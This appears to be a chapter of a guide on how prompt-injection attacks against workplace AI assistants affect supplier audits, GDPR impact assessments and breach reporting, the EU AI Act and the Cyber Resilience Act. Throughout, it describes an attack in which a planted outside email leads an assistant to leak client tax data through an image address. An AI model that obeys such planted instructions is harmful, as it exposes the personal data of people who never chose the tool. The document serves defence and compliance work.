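In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's controls. The supplier describes its system and selects controls to meet published criteria. Only the security criteria are compulsory. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. If the supplier has no control for instructions hidden in retrieved text, the auditor may have nothing to test on that point and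 can still give a clean opinion.

Two parts of a SOC 2 report deserve a close reading. One lists the controls that customers must operate themselves, which may include file permissions and the choice of connected apps. The other lists subcontractors whose controls the auditor excluded from the audit. If the assistant is built on another company's model, that company may be one of them.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how an organisation manages information security. The auditor checks that the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, reviews them and corrects failures. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to the management of AI, including assessments of how a system could affect people. Under either standard, the certificate would look the same whether the supplier had studied prompt injection thoroughly or had judged the risk to be small. Neither certificate shows how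 often attacks succeed against a product. The buyer should ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the supplier chose and its reasons for leaving others out.

A buyer can get more from a few specific questions:

- **Which features does the audit cover?** The answer should name the assistant, its connectors and any tool that runs code. A certificate for the company's cloud storage says little about an assistant launched last month.
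- **Which control deals with instructions in emails, files and web pages, and how did the auditor test it?** "Our filter blocks prompt injection" leaves the second half unanswered.
- **What were the results of your own attack tests?** The buyer needs the number of attempts, the product version, the date, and whether the testers adapted their attacks after each failure.
- **If the model obeys a planted request, what stops the data from leaving?** A useful answer covers each outbound channel, including images, saved files and background processing.
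- **Can our logs separate the assistant's actions from the employee's, and identify the text behind each one?** The buyer should ask for a sample record, and check how long the supplier keeps it.
- **When will you tell us about a new tool or a reported flaw?** Repairs can take months, as some did for Copilot, and a customer who knows of a flaw may be able to restrict the affected feature in the meantime.

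The accountancy firm can put a documented answer into its plan as an inherited statement, with the supplier's test report as evidence. If the supplier offers only a certificate, the firm lists the control as untested and runs its own test before letting the assistant open client tax files.

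## How the threat model changes European data protection and product security files

The accountancy firm describes its system and safeguards in a system security plan, but in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) it has to describe what could happen to the people whose data the system uses. In Path 1, an outside email leads the assistant to copy client tax data into an image address. The people affected are the owners, directors and staff of client companies, who did not choose the assistant and may not know that the firm has one.

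If the firm is based in the EU, it has to write the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) itself. Two newer laws, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, put most of their duties on the vendor, which may have to keep a file on the product's security.

### What the GDPR requires before and after a leak

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people. An assistant that can search thousands of tax files probably meets that test. The DPIA must describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to people, and set out measures against those risks. The organisation must review the DPIA when the risk changes.

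If the risk would still be high after those measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. A partner therefore can't accept a high risk to a client's employees without that consultation, even if they can accept a residual risk to the firm's own business.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and a process for regularly testing the safeguards. It does not require organisations to stop every attack. But now that researchers have published EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, an organisation would find it hard to argue that a leak of this kind was unforeseeable.

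Such a leak can count as a personal data breach even though the tax manager was entitled to read the file. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure of personal data or unauthorised access to it, and nobody authorised disclosure to the stranger. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on behalf of EU regulators, gives the example of student data sent to the wrong mailing list, where the sender may also have been entitled to read the data.

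Article 33 requires the organisation to notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely. The UK version sets the same deadline for notifying the Information Commissioner (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 33 GDPR Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner*). If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the organisation to tell the people affected as well.

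A vendor that handles the data on a customer's behalf must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. A flaw that nobody has exploited is not a breach, so Copilot's customers would not normally have received early warning of ReLeak under this duty.

The European Commission has proposed extending the 72-hour deadline for notifying breaches to 96 hours and limiting notification to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations would follow. In November, Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported that no obligation had yet changed.

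### What the Dutch assessments of Copilot covered

Dutch public bodies have published detailed DPIAs of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which other organisations can consult when writing their own. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, commissioned one for education. SLM Rijk, which manages the Dutch government's contracts with large software suppliers, carried out its own and described it in *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024).

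SURF's assessment examined the paid education licence, which lets Copilot read internal documents in SharePoint, OneDrive and Exchange. The first version, published in December 2024, found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to the Dutch trade publication Computable. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) reported that SURF advised institutions not to allow Copilot.

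Nine months later, the consultancy Privacy Company lowered the ratings in its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) because Microsoft had taken or announced measures against all four high risks. Two fell only to medium, because the measures were not yet sufficient or the assessors could not yet verify them. One was that Copilot's answers could contain inaccurate or incomplete personal data. The other was that Microsoft kept pseudonymised metadata about Copilot's use for 18 months.

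| Date | Ratings | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Four high risks, seven groups of smaller risks | Do not allow Copilot |
| September 2025 | Two medium risks, nine low | Consider limited use, with many precautions |
| May 2026 | Two medium risks remain | Responsible use remains possible |

The last row relies on Microsoft's account. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser (2026), the company's public sector lead, maintains that customers can use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR.

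The first assessment came out before Aim Labs had built EchoLeak. The update came out three months after EchoLeak was disclosed, but neither Privacy Company's summary nor Kimmijser's mentions prompt injection. They discuss risks from what Microsoft does with data and from errors the model makes without an attacker. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), written for Dutch municipalities, comes closer to Path 1 by warning that Copilot can reach SharePoint documents that an organisation has not properly restricted. However, its example is of an employee who sees too much, while Path 1 involves a stranger benefiting from access the employee is supposed to have.

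Some of the Dutch findings do apply to planted text. The accuracy risk overlaps with the false answers in Path 3, although an assessor who tests accuracy only with ordinary questions would miss false answers caused by planted text. Privacy Company also recommends blocking Copilot's access to Bing for privacy reasons. That would remove web pages as a source of untrusted text, but incoming email would remain. The block also might not stop a browser from contacting Bing's image service, which was the relay in SearchLeak.

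Privacy Company's low ratings apply only if the institution takes the recommended measures, so another organisation cannot copy them into its own DPIA. It can borrow a structure from Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025), a template for public bodies that broadly follows the Irish regulator's. The text will need regular revision. The Danish agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It replaced the first version of their 245-page *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) after 12 weeks.

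### Path 1 as a DPIA entry

Before writing its threat model, the accountancy firm might have described the risk in its DPIA as "unauthorised access to client data, mitigated by access controls". The access controls work correctly throughout Path 1, so that entry would not have covered the attack. The new entry uses the invented test results from the threat model and adds the attack's effect on people.

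| Part of the DPIA | Entry for Path 1 |
|---|---|
| Processing | The assistant searches mail and tax files to answer employees' questions. Text from outside emails joins the same prompt |
| People affected | Owners, directors and staff of client companies. One tax manager can open the files of about 200 clients |
| Possible harm | A stranger obtains someone's name, identity number, income or bank details, and uses them for identity fraud or a convincing scam |
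| Likelihood before measures | Medium. The model wrote an image address containing tax data in 9 of 300 trials, and the vendor's default settings allowed a service that could have passed it on |
| Severity | High, because people cannot easily replace an identity number or make a stranger forget their income |
| Measures | Images load only from the firm's own account on its file store; managers can open only their own clients' files; the security team investigates every refused image request |
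| Evidence | None of 40 forms of outside image request loaded with the restriction on, and all 40 did with it off |
| Remaining risk | Low likelihood, high severity. A fault in the chat window or file store could let a request out |
| Decision | The tax partner approves, after advice from the data protection officer. The firm will consult the regulator first if a later test raises the remaining risk to high |
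| Review | After a failed test, or any change to the model, the image sources or the files the assistant can open |

The 9 in 300 figure applies only to the planted emails in that test and doesn't measure the chance that a client will suffer a leak this year, so the firm gives likelihood in words, with the evidence beside them. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a consultant's guide, recommends four levels for both likelihood and severity and lists EchoLeak among the documented risks. It adds that German tax advisers need to separately assess their duty of secrecy under criminal law, so the same leak could have consequences beyond the GDPR.

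The firm also has to assess necessity, which its threat model did not cover. In Path 1, the manager asks only what is outstanding that week, and the assistant can answer from mail and calendar entries without opening any tax file. The firm could require the employee to select a client before the assistant opens that client's folder. If a general question then retrieved a planted request, the assistant would have no tax data to copy, even if the image restriction had failed.

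Finally, the DPIA has to cover the prompt log and how long the firm keeps it. If the firm deletes the log too soon, it may be unable to investigate a flaw discovered later. Cato published ReLeak about four months after its first report to Microsoft, so a customer with 90 days of logs could not have checked the whole period. Six months would have covered it, though not any attack before Cato's discovery. Keeping logs longer also gives an intruder more to steal, and the Dutch assessors objected to 18 months even for pseudonymised metadata. The firm settles on six months, allows only its security team to read the log, and records its reasons.

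### Deciding whether to report a breach

Suppose an update to the chat window breaks the image restriction. At 9:00 on a Monday, the firm's network monitoring flags an image request to an unfamiliar server. At 14:00, the security team matches the request to an answer in the prompt log and finds that the image's address contained a client director's name, identity number and bank details.

The European Data Protection Board considers an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. On that reading, the 72 hours start no later than 14:00 on Monday and end no later than 14:00 on Thursday. The Board expects a prompt investigation, so the firm could not have extended the deadline by leaving the alert until Wednesday. A cautious firm would count from 9:00.

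The firm also has to establish whether it is a controller or a processor. It is probably the controller for its tax work, meaning that it decides how and why to use the data, so it has to notify the regulator. If it had been running a client's payroll on the client's instructions, it would probably be a processor, and would then have to tell the client, who would decide whether to notify the regulator.

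| What the firm finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The browser refused the request | No notice, because the data did not reach the stranger. Record the incident and find the email |
| An outside server received the director's identity number and bank details | Notify the regulator within 72 hours and tell the director, because fraud is a serious possibility |
| An outside server received only a company's turnover | Probably no GDPR notice, because the figure describes a company. Check the firm's duty of confidentiality to the client |
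| A request went out, but the firm cannot tell what it contained | Notify on the basis of what the assistant had read, then send further details as they emerge |

The reason for the last decision is that the exception in Article 33 applies only when a risk is unlikely, and missing records don't make a risk unlikely. The GDPR lets an organisation supply information in phases, but the organisation must record every breach internally, including those it decides not to report.

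The notice has to give the approximate number of people affected where possible. Advisera's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* reproduces the full list of contents. The firm's estimate depends heavily on its logs:

| Question | Record the firm needs | What it would have to consider without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Did a request leave? | The browser's or network's record of image requests | Every harmful address in an answer may have reached the attacker |
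| What did it contain? | The full answer, including the image address | Anything in the files that the assistant had read |
| Whose data was it? | The list of files in the prompt, linked to clients | Anyone in the files of the manager's 200 clients |
| Who else received the email? | The identity of the planted email, and a search of all mailboxes | The same attack may have worked on other employees |

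The only name in the file store's log is the manager's, so from that log alone the firm could not rule out a leak of any tax file opened that day. The prompt log narrows the possible leak to one client's file, and the image address narrows it to three details about one person. The firm needs the whole address, not just the server name, because in EchoLeak the browser contacted only Microsoft Teams. If the vendor's own servers had sent the data, as they did when Copilot saved a file in ReLeak, the firm's network would have no record of it. The contract should therefore require the vendor to supply its records within a day or so of a request.

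### When the AI Act treats an assistant as high-risk

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Most of the security requirements apply only to high-risk systems. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes employment decisions and credit scoring. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision.

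The EU's list of high-risk AI uses includes ranking job applicants but not preparing clients' tax returns, and an employee could ask the same assistant to do either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification therefore depends on how the provider presents the product. If the provider's documents and marketing describe an assistant as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a manager ranking candidates. According to Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool that materially influences a decision can be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice.

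On that reading, many general workplace assistants could be high-risk unless their providers rewrite their sales material. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

A deployer can also become a provider. If the accountancy firm turned a general assistant that was not high-risk into a tool for selecting staff, it could take on the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, would then require the original provider to help, including by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, which should include a tendency to follow planted instructions. But if the original provider clearly stated that customers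 must not turn its product into a high-risk system, this duty does not apply, and the firm would need its own evidence.

The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors often replace the models behind their assistants, and providers and regulators could well disagree about which replacements count as significant changes.

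### What Article 15 and Annex IV would add

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. It mentions several AI-specific attacks, such as poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, but the hostile email in Path 1 fits its general description of an attack well.

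No provider can guarantee that a model will ignore every planted request, but an assistant may still be able to comply with Article 15. The article requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risk, and it applies to the whole system, not just the model. A provider could reasonably argue that its assistant is resilient if the model sometimes follows a planted request but the software then blocks the data from being sent. The provider would need test evidence for every outbound channel, since a documented block can fail, as it did in Copilot's code interpreter.

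The evidence belongs in the technical documentation described in Annex IV. Among other things, the provider has to record the system's intended purpose and architecture, its cybersecurity measures, the foreseeable risks, changes over its lifetime, and test reports that a responsible person has dated and signed. If Path 1 concerned a high-risk assistant, the provider's file might change like this:

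| Part of the file | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | "The model receives the user's request and relevant business data." | "The model receives the user's request together with text that outsiders can write, including email." |
| Foreseeable risk | "The model may produce inaccurate answers." | "An outside email may cause the model to put confidential data into an image address." |
| Cybersecurity measures | "A classifier blocks prompt injection." | "A classifier blocks some planted requests. The interface refuses images from any server outside the customer's own account." |
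| Test report | "The classifier blocked 99% of known attacks." | Results for the classifier and for direct image requests, with the product version, number of attempts and any failures |

Regulators can demand this file, but a customer normally receives only the instructions for use. The instructions must also state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested and the circumstances that could affect it. Under the AI Act, deployers are expected to use these instructions in their DPIAs. Public bodies and some other deployers must separately assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. Under the 2026 amendments, they can refer to relevant parts of the DPIA instead of repeating them. Smaller providers can use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

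A provider that follows harmonised standards is presumed to comply, but most of these standards are unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until a cybersecurity standard is published, a provider has to justify its own choice of attacks, tests and acceptable results.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and exploited flaws

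The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, and its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. It also covers a cloud service if the manufacturer designed the service for a product that needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act probably covers an assistant in a desktop or mobile application with its own cloud service, but probably not one that customers use only through a web page. Other security laws may still apply to the provider of a web-only assistant. Whether the Act covers the accountancy firm's assistant therefore depends on how the vendor supplies it.

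For a product within the Act, the manufacturer has to assess cybersecurity risks, use the results from design to maintenance, and keep the assessment up to date. The threat model could supply much of this assessment, including every outbound channel and the outsider who has no account. The manufacturer must also release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Prompt injection makes this difficult because the weakness is well known and nobody can remove it from the model. However, the Act counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. The manufacturer's argument therefore depends, as under Article 15, on whether the controls outside the model work.

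Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12 of that Act counts as satisfying the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires, so the manufacturer can combine the paperwork for the two laws but still needs evidence of that protection.

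Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a national response team, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

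A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Cato's ReLeak demonstrations would not have triggered a report on their own, because Cato knew of no real attack. But after a leak like the firm's on Monday, the planted email, the answer containing the image address and the record of the outgoing request could together be the first reliable evidence that criminals were using the flaw. The firm should send them to the vendor that afternoon, with the client's details removed, so that the vendor can warn its other customers while the firm prepares its own notice.
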